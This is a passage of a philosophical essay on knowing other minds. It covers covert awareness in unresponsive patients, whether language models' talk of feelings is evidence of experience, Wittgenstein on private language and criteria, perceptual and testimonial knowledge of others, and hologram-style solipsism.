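Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, combined results from 353 adults at six centres. The researchers gave the patients tasks such as imagining tennis or opening and closing a hand, and looked for a response using brain scans, scalp electrodes (EEG), or both. Of the 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25 per cent) showed such a response.

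About half of those 60 had already shown other signs of awareness, such as following something with their eyes. The study's percentages imply that about one in five patients diagnosed as being in a coma or vegetative state responded (roughly 28 of 140).

The other 112 patients could visibly follow commands or speak intelligibly, but only 43 of them, or 38 per cent, responded to the task. The test therefore misses many people who can follow commands. Suppose that it detects 38 per cent of those who can and is wrongly positive for 5 per cent of those who can't (the 5 per cent is invented). A positive result then multiplies the odds that a patient can follow commands by 38/5, or 7.6. A negative result multiplies them by 62/95, or about 0.65, so it is only weak evidence that the patient can't. Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, mentions a patient who failed such a test but later recovered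 enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

The weight of a positive result depends on the true rate of false alarms. If that rate were 19 per cent, a positive result would only double the odds. There is some reason for concern, because the proportion of unresponsive patients who passed ranged from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another, and scans and EEG agreed little better than chance. Bodien and colleagues attribute the range partly to differences in methods and patients, and say that the centres designed their analyses to avoid false alarms. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* (2026) describes a direct check, in which researchers run the published EEG analyses on recordings from patients who had been given no command, so that every positive result must be a false alarm.

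A newer kind of test lets patients hear the effect of what they do. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026) reports that unresponsive patients in intensive care controlled a computer tone through a standard EEG. If the tone changes in the particular way doctors ask for, they have good evidence that the patient is controlling it.

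None of these tests reveals much about what the patients experience. *Consensus on covert awareness* (2025) found that an international panel of experts preferred the term "covert awareness" for such cases. But a patient can show that she understands an instruction without showing whether she is frightened, bored or in pain. Hawkins, who cares for patients with severe brain injuries, says families ask about exactly this. She recommends that doctors presume such patients are conscious whatever the scans show, because it would be worse to neglect a conscious patient than to comfort an unconscious one. This is advice about how to act under uncertainty, so someone could follow it while thinking a particular patient probably feels nothing.

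Shea and Bayne want to use more than voluntary action as evidence of consciousness. They compare consciousness to hepatitis C. Doctors noticed that certain signs tended to occur together, inferred that an unknown virus was causing them, and only later identified the virus and developed a direct test for it. Researchers could similarly look for signs that occur together when people are conscious, such as speech, voluntary movement, kinds of learning and patterns of brain activity. If the signs form a cluster, the best explanation may be a single underlying property. Doctors could then look for the less obvious signs in a patient who can't speak, move or follow instructions.

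This improves on Pargetter's method because it relies on many independent signs instead of a single groan. It might also show that there is no single property to find. But the researchers have to begin with people they already take to be conscious, so the method is better at extending our belief in other minds to difficult cases than at answering a solipsist.

### Machines that learned from human writing

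Nobody had trained the woman in the scanner to produce brain activity that would convince a neurologist. Language models, by contrast, learn from a large amount of text in which people describe pain, boredom and grief. When a model writes "I feel anxious", we can explain the sentence without supposing that the model feels anything, because anxious people write such sentences and the model has learned to continue text as people do.

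In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing considered how to judge whether a machine has a mind. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine or a person thinks is to be that machine or person, which leads to solipsism. He observed that we usually avoid endless argument by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most of Jefferson's supporters to give up their objection rather than become solipsists.

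Turing was right that we shouldn't demand more certainty about machines' minds than we have about people's. But a person who believes in her neighbour's mind because it best explains his behaviour is relying on more than politeness, and she can apply the same standard to machines and reach a different conclusion. She will think a man writhing on the floor at home is in pain, but if he does it on stage, she will probably think he is acting. Turing did recognise that imitation could explain a machine's behaviour. He suggested questioning a machine about the wording of a sonnet it had written, to find out whether it had merely learned its lines like a parrot. A model that has learned from many discussions of poetry may answer such questions well, so the interview no longer distinguishes a mind from an imitation as he hoped.

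Scientists who study pain in animals look for behaviour such as tending a wound. This is useful evidence in a crab, because the crab hasn't learned from people which behaviour persuades them. A language model has learned from text that contains the signs people use to recognise feelings, so it can reproduce those signs whether or not it feels anything, and without intending to deceive. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch named this difficulty the gaming problem in a 2023 essay, *What Has Feelings?*

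If a model would talk about pain equally often whether or not it felt any, the talk is no evidence either way. The same is true when a developer has trained a model to deny having feelings, since the model would deny them in either case.

People also learn to talk about feelings from others, but a child cries and pulls his hand away from hot things before he knows the word "pain". His parents therefore have evidence of pain that doesn't depend on his learning to talk about it, whereas nearly everything a language model does depends on what it learned from text.

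Shea and Bayne's search for a cluster of signs faces the same problem. In people, talk of pain goes with avoiding its cause and asking for relief, perhaps because of a shared underlying state. In a language model, these signs may occur together only because they do in human writing. In 2024, Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and their colleagues, including Birch, had models play a text game in which the highest-scoring option also carried a stated penalty of pain. Several models gave up points once the described pain became severe enough. An animal's willingness to give something up to avoid an injury is useful evidence of pain, but a model could make the same trade because people in stories do.

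Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed keeping a system from learning about consciousness from people, then testing whether it arrived at ideas such as a mind surviving the death of its body. If it did, imitation would be a poor explanation. But a developer would have to remove far more than philosophy books from the system's training data, since ordinary stories often describe pain, dread and memories. A system that failed the test might also have feelings, as a cat presumably does without any theory of consciousness.

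A more recent proposal is to trace what causes a model to talk about feelings. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-Spartans", who have trained themselves never to show pain however much they feel. We can't tell from their silence whether they are in pain, because we know their training would produce it either way. Researchers could likewise examine a model's internal workings to find out whether its talk of pain comes from a role it is playing, a phrase it has memorised, or some state that changes with how the model itself is doing. The experiments with planted concepts show that researchers can already connect some of a model's reports to particular internal states.

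In 2025, Cameron Berg and his colleagues identified internal features of a Llama model associated with deception and role-play, and found that the model claimed to have experiences more often when they suppressed those features. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that such claims are just role-play. It doesn't show that the claims are true, because a model that learned from the writing of conscious people, who mostly wrote as themselves, might describe itself as conscious whenever it isn't playing a part.

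Tracing can therefore rule out some bad reasons for believing a report, but it isn't enough to justify believing it. Suppose researchers found that a model's talk of pain depended on an internal state that registered damage and made the model avoid it. They would have explained the talk without mentioning any feeling, just as Stemmer explained the groan. An observer of an injured man can also point out that he has a brain like hers and that such injuries hurt her. A language model is built so differently from her that her own case is a much weaker guide to whether its internal states feel like anything.

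## Knowing other minds without inference, and how certain one can be

A man who sees his daughter fall off her bicycle and howl seems to know that she is in pain without working it out. Mill or Pargetter could say that he infers it too quickly to notice, or that he could defend his belief with an inference if challenged. But several philosophers think he needs no inference, though they disagree about what takes its place and whether it would satisfy a solipsist.

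### A diary with one word in it

Mill assumed that a person can understand "pain" from her own case before she knows whether it applies to anyone else. Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) tests this assumption by asking whether there could be a language whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains that nobody else could understand such a language, even in principle. A diary in code wouldn't count, because somebody else could crack the code.

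Suppose a woman tries to invent a private language. She has a certain sensation, concentrates on it and writes "S" in her diary, intending to write "S" whenever it returns. A week later she feels something and writes "S" again. If "S" now means whatever she is feeling, her entry is neither right nor wrong, because the same feeling would have to give the word its meaning and make the entry true. Wittgenstein says that whatever seems correct to her will then be correct, so we can't talk about "correct" here.

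If she says instead that "S" means the sensation she named last week, it is still unclear how she named it. She could have been concentrating on the feeling's strength, its location or her whole state of mind, and nothing she did settled which later feelings would count as the same. In ordinary life, we already know from the word "sensation" what sort of thing a new name is for, but she can't use that word because other people understand it.

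Anthony Kenny pointed out that Wittgenstein was asking whether she ever gave "S" a meaning that she could remember or forget, not whether she would always apply "S" to the right sensation. Many critics took the argument as a complaint about memory, and objected that people can also misremember what "red" means. In a later version of the story, she discovers that her blood pressure rises whenever she writes "S", so the sign has a use, but one that a doctor could also learn.

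Wittgenstein suggests that children learn the word "pain" when they hurt themselves and cry, and adults teach them exclamations and later sentences to use instead. On this account, "I'm in pain" replaces a cry and does not describe a private object.

The New Statesman (2024) calls another passage in the book Wittgenstein's most famous thought experiment. Everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's box. People could have different things in their boxes, or nothing at all, and still use the word "beetle" with each other as before. Wittgenstein is describing what would follow *if* "pain" named an object that only its owner could inspect. He rejects that picture because pain obviously does matter to how we use the word, so some readers misread him when they take the passage to mean that sensations are unimportant or unreal. Mill could object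 that the comparison is unfair, because pains make people cry out and the beetles don't make anyone do anything.

If Wittgenstein is right, a solipsist can't begin with a private understanding of "pain" and then wonder whether anybody else feels pain. But the word can have a public meaning even if a particular person isn't in pain now. To know that the girl who fell off her bicycle is in pain, her father also needs some connection between pain and what she does.

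### Criteria and symptoms

Wittgenstein distinguished two kinds of answer to the question "How do you know?" In an example that the commentator Oku quotes, a falling barometer is a *symptom* of rain, because people learned from experience that the two go together. Feeling wet and cold is a *criterion* of rain, because people learn that rain makes them wet as part of learning the word "rain", rather than discovering it separately.

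On this view, behaviour is a criterion of mental states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who goes red in the face, shouts and waves his arms. Behaving in this way is part of what it is to be angry, and we learned the word "anger" from such behaviour, so we don't infer a hidden anger from what we observe.

In 1965 Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor objected that the argument for criteria leaves out a third possibility. Its premise is that if groaning entitles us to say that someone is in pain, then either groaning is a criterion of pain or experience has shown that the two go together. But physicists detect particles they can't observe by relying on a theory, which they accept because it is simple and predicts well. A child who learns to talk about feelings may similarly be learning a theory that explains what people do. Defenders of criteria answer that if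 we treat pain as something hidden behind behaviour, we again have to worry that it might be missing in everyone else. That consequence is unwelcome, but it doesn't show that Chihara and Fodor are wrong.

People can also groan without being in pain, so meeting a criterion doesn't seem to guarantee that the feeling exists. Crispin Wright accepts this. He thinks a man's shouting entitles us to say he is angry as long as we know of nothing that counts against it, just as getting wet entitles us to say it is raining until we notice a film crew with hoses. He admits this leaves some room for scepticism. Stanley Cavell thinks criteria are meant to tell us what *counts* as pain, not to settle whether someone feels it. This is why an audience can recognise that an actor is playing someone in pain and not someone who is bored.

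### Ascribing experiences to oneself

P. F. Strawson argued in 1959 that to ascribe experiences to herself, a person must also ascribe them to others, or at least "be prepared to" do so (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). "Is in pain" is a description like "is tall", and someone who couldn't make sense of applying it to anyone else wouldn't have understood it. Gareth Evans later made the requirement more general. To think that Tom is angry, a person must have an idea of being angry that she could also use in thoughts about Dick or Harry.

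To apply such a description to other people, we have to be able to pick them out, and we can't pick out minds apart from bodies. We pick out people, who have both physical properties, such as weighing eleven stone, and mental ones, such as having a headache. Strawson concluded that the concept of a person is basic, rather than constructed by adding a hidden mind to a visible body.

But being prepared to ascribe pain to others doesn't mean there are any others. The last survivor of a nuclear war could say that she was lonely and understand the word. Strawson's defenders can reply by appealing to his view of persons rather than his point about descriptions. If we see a person when a man groans, and not a body that may or may not have a mind, the solipsist's question doesn't arise. Critics call this behaviourism. The defenders answer that they aren't reducing pain to groaning, because they distinguish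 a groan that expresses pain from one that is mere noise. A solipsist can still ask how anyone tells the two apart.

### Seeing that someone is angry

Quassim Cassam holds that we can often see what another person is feeling. In *On Knowing I am Not Alone in the Universe*, Eilan discusses Cassam's example of a college bursar whose financial plans are being harshly criticized by a colleague at a meeting. The bursar's face is flushed, his hands twitch and his jaw is set. Cassam says that anyone who glances at him can see that he is furious.

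Cassam draws on the work of Fred Dretske, who agreed that we can't see another person's anger. But we can't see the heat in a metal rod either, and we can still see *that* the rod is hot when it glows. On Dretske's account, an onlooker sees that the bursar is angry if four conditions hold:

1. She sees the bursar.
2. He is angry.
3. In the circumstances, he wouldn't look the way he does unless he were angry.
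4. She believes that condition 3 holds, and so takes him to be angry.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. If the bursar also goes red and twitches when he has drunk too much coffee, a stranger can't see that he is angry, but his wife may be able to, because she knows the difference.

John McDowell thinks that behaviour can be more than a reliable sign of someone's mental state. When someone really is expressing anger, the anger shows in his face, and an onlooker who sees the expression has a guarantee that he is angry.

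This seems to conflict with the fact that people pretend. Suppose the bursar is calm but fakes fury to win sympathy, so well that nobody could tell. What the onlooker sees then doesn't guarantee that he is angry. The objection is that real anger would have looked the same to her, so she would have had no guarantee in that case either. McDowell rejects this inference. In his view, the onlooker sees either a man expressing his anger or a man who merely appears to, and she has better grounds in the first case even though she can't tell it from the second. Her ability to recognise anger can therefore give her knowledge when it works, even though it sometimes fails.

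Parrott (2025), in *Expression, testimony, and other minds*, defends a similar view with an example from biology, although he doesn't think the knowledge is perceptual. Harmless hoverflies have evolved to look like wasps. This protects them from pigeons only because pigeons can recognise wasps by their appearance. To explain the disguise, we have to say that the pigeon's ability is to recognise *wasps*, not things that are either wasps or hoverflies. Similarly, an actor or a liar can fool us only because we can recognise genuine expressions of feeling.

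Parrott is right that pretence depends on the real thing, just as forged banknotes depend on real ones. But a pigeon that identifies a wasp in a garden full of convincing hoverflies is right by luck. Whether an onlooker knows that the bursar is angry therefore seems to depend partly on how much pretending goes on around her, which is close to Dretske's third condition. Sometimes, though, pretence isn't a serious possibility. Wittgenstein remarks that lying has to be learned, and that a dog trained to howl as if in pain would not thereby be pretending. A parent has no reason to wonder whether a newborn's cry is an act.

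### Being told

People mostly learn about things like a friend's hope for a Labour victory by being told, since they usually can't see such a hope in her face. Gomes (2014) argues in *Testimony and Other Minds* that testimony can be a *basic* source of knowledge about other minds, meaning that it can provide such knowledge without depending on knowledge of other minds already gained through inference or perception.

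H. H. Price had called this kind of appeal circular in 1938, and Cassam agrees. To treat a sound as somebody telling me something, I must assume that somebody who thinks is there. Gomes grants that I must know this, but denies that I must know it *independently* of what I am told. He compares testimony with sight. A woman who sees a pig in the garden knows that a pig is there and that she is perceiving one, and she didn't have to establish the second fact before learning the first. In the same way, when Priya says that she is tired, her listener can learn from the same words both that she is tired and that she is a thinker.

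Parrott replies that hearing words is less like seeing a pig than Gomes supposes. Suppose a neighbour, Sue, says "I feel frustrated with the Council." She could be complaining, joking, rehearsing a part or quoting someone else. Her listener learns how she feels only if he recognises that she means to inform him. She doesn't normally state that intention, so he has to gather it from the way she expresses herself. If Parrott is right, testimony depends on knowledge that comes from expressive behaviour.

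Parrott accepts that Gomes's argument would work if testimony were as much like perception as some philosophers think. Gomes could say that people normally hear a complaint as a complaint straight away. But they would still be understanding Sue's intention, which she hasn't put into words. Testimony probably isn't the original source of our knowledge of other minds, though it greatly extends that knowledge.

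### Saying "you"

Eilan thinks our relationships with other people are part of how we know that we aren't alone, and that perceptual accounts, like inferential ones, leave them out. She quotes Thomas Reid's complaint that Berkeley's philosophy reduced his family and friends to "a parcel of ideas" in his own head. In 1925 C. D. Broad admitted that strong emotions are bound up with the belief in other minds, but said philosophers should stifle these emotions while they look for a justification.

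She accepts that someone can look at a stranger and know that he is sad. But she argues that looking alone could never give anyone the *idea* of another point of view, that is, of somebody else who thinks of himself as "I". Drawing on the philosopher Martin Buber, she says we get this idea by addressing people and having them address us.

For example, a woman at a party tries to catch a friend's eye to ask how she is. If the friend is facing her but thinking about something else, the attempt fails. If the friend looks back and responds, each is aware of the other as "you", which neither could be on her own. When the friend says "I'm sad", the woman learns something she would express as "You are sad", and so learns that there is another "I". Eilan counts the looks and sounds that babies and adults exchange from about three months of age as an early form of this mutual awareness.

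Anita Avramides agrees that our involvement with other people is fundamental but doesn't think it gives us *knowledge* that they exist. When we hear a cry, we go to help without first assuring ourselves that it comes from a person. On her view, which draws on Wittgenstein's late notes *On Certainty*, the existence of other people belongs to the framework within which we know or doubt particular things about them. Eilan answers that a practical relationship can also be a way of knowing. Whether the woman at the party succeeds in her attempt depends on how her friend responds.

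A solipsist will ask how the woman knows that her friend really responded, since a perfect imitation of a person would also look back and smile. Eilan's account implies that with an imitation, the woman would only have *tried* to think of someone as "you", and she could not have noticed the difference.

### Everyday and radical doubt

Avramides distinguishes everyday doubt about what somebody thinks or feels, such as whether your aunt really likes the scarf you gave her, from radical doubt about whether anyone else thinks or feels anything at all. You can investigate the everyday doubt by asking your cousin or noticing whether your aunt ever wears the scarf. None of this helps with the radical doubt, because your aunt and cousin would behave the same way if they were mindless automata.

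The possibility that people are pretending supports only everyday doubts about what they feel. If your aunt pretends to like a scarf because she wants to spare your feelings, she has a mind. To get from "I am sometimes wrong about what people feel" to "perhaps nobody else feels anything", a sceptic needs a different kind of scenario, in which other people only seem to have minds.

Dretske recognised that his account deals only with everyday doubt. He thought he could see that his wife was angry, but not that she had a mind, because an automaton would look the same. On his view, we presuppose that other people have minds, whereas Cassam thinks we can know it.

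Even feeling another person's pain would not remove the radical doubt, for the reason Ayer gives about telepathy. A woman who seemed to feel her neighbour's toothache would have an ache of her own, and would still have to find out whether he felt one. Wittgenstein questions the slogan that nobody else can have my pain, because two people can have the same pain in the sense in which two chairs can be exactly the same. But the woman can't compare her ache with her neighbour's unless he has one. Better evidence therefore couldn't let her know other minds as she knows her own, which is a reason to doubt that knowing about other people requires this.

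### Whether one must rule out the holograms

Epistemological solipsism is the view that one doesn't *know* that other minds exist, even if they do. Helton (2021), in *Epistemological Solipsism as a Route to External World Skepticism*, does not endorse it but argues that it is harder to refute than most philosophers suppose. She asks you to imagine that you are the last human being, with a normal body on a normal planet. Everyone you meet is a hologram. Super-intelligent machines designed the holograms to look, sound, feel and smell like people, perhaps to study how you would behave in company, and the holograms have no more of a mental life than toasters. The machines themselves may have since ceased to exist. The argument is short:

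1. If you don't know that you aren't in this situation, you don't know that other minds exist.
2. You don't know that you aren't in this situation.
3. So you don't know that other minds exist.

The first premise relies on closure, the principle that if you know one thing, and know that it implies another, then you know the other thing. For example, if you know that you parked on Morris Street, you know that you didn't park on Witherspoon Street.

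If the argument works, you lose your knowledge of politics, religion, art and tradition as well as your knowledge of what your friends feel. Helton points out that all of this knowledge depends on there being other minds. For example, you couldn't know that a parliament had passed a law, because a law requires people who meant to pass one.

A behaviourist would say that holograms which behaved just like people would have minds. Helton answers with Ned Block's imaginary computer program, which holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous list and doesn't seem to understand anything. Comparing the holograms' brains with yours might not expose them, because their designers could have given them convincing images of brains that had nothing to do with how the holograms worked.

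The obvious remaining reply is that the story is far-fetched and that real people explain what you see much better. Helton compares her story with Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, which some philosophers and physicists take seriously. She suggests that designers who cared about suffering might prefer to simulate one conscious person among mindless figures than to create billions who could suffer. This is the weakest part of her case, because most of what you know about computers and their future comes from other people, and if those people are holograms, you have little reason to trust what they have told you. But a sceptic can succeed without showing that the story is probable, as long as she persuades you that knowledge requires ruling it out.

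Many philosophers deny that knowing something requires ruling out every way one could be mistaken. A man who looks out of the window and sees rain knows that it is raining, even if he hasn't checked whether the water is coming from a film crew's hoses. Externalists such as Alvin Goldman hold that knowledge depends on whether a belief is connected to the facts in the right way, for example through a reliable process, and that the believer doesn't have to prove that it is.

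Dretske used this idea to limit scepticism about other minds. He conceded that nobody knows solipsism to be false, but he rejected closure, so he could still claim to know that his wife was angry. However, he would then have to say something like "I know she's angry, but I don't know that she has a mind", which sounds absurd.

Cassam avoids this by rejecting the second premise. It must be *true* that the bursar wouldn't look like that unless he were angry, but the onlooker doesn't have to know this. She would need to know it only to know that she knows he is angry. If the bursar is angry and conditions are normal, she knows that he is angry, and she can work out from this that he has a mind and isn't a hologram.

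Helton doubts that perception is reliable enough for this, because we regularly perceive lifeless things as alive. For example, people readily see simple moving shapes as chasing each other. That shows perception is unreliable about shapes on a screen. It may still be reliable about people in front of us, but we can't measure how reliable either perception or Mill's inference is about people without already knowing which of them have minds.

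Cassam's reply therefore gives us knowledge only if the world is roughly as we think it is. A woman surrounded by holograms could give the same reply and be wrong. If being certain means being unable to make a mistake, nobody is certain that anyone else has a mind. But people usually call themselves certain when they have no reason for doubt, and the bare possibility of holograms isn't a reason to think there are any. The father picking up his howling daughter is certain in this ordinary sense, and Wittgenstein thought we are certain in this way of what is going on in someone else "in countless cases".
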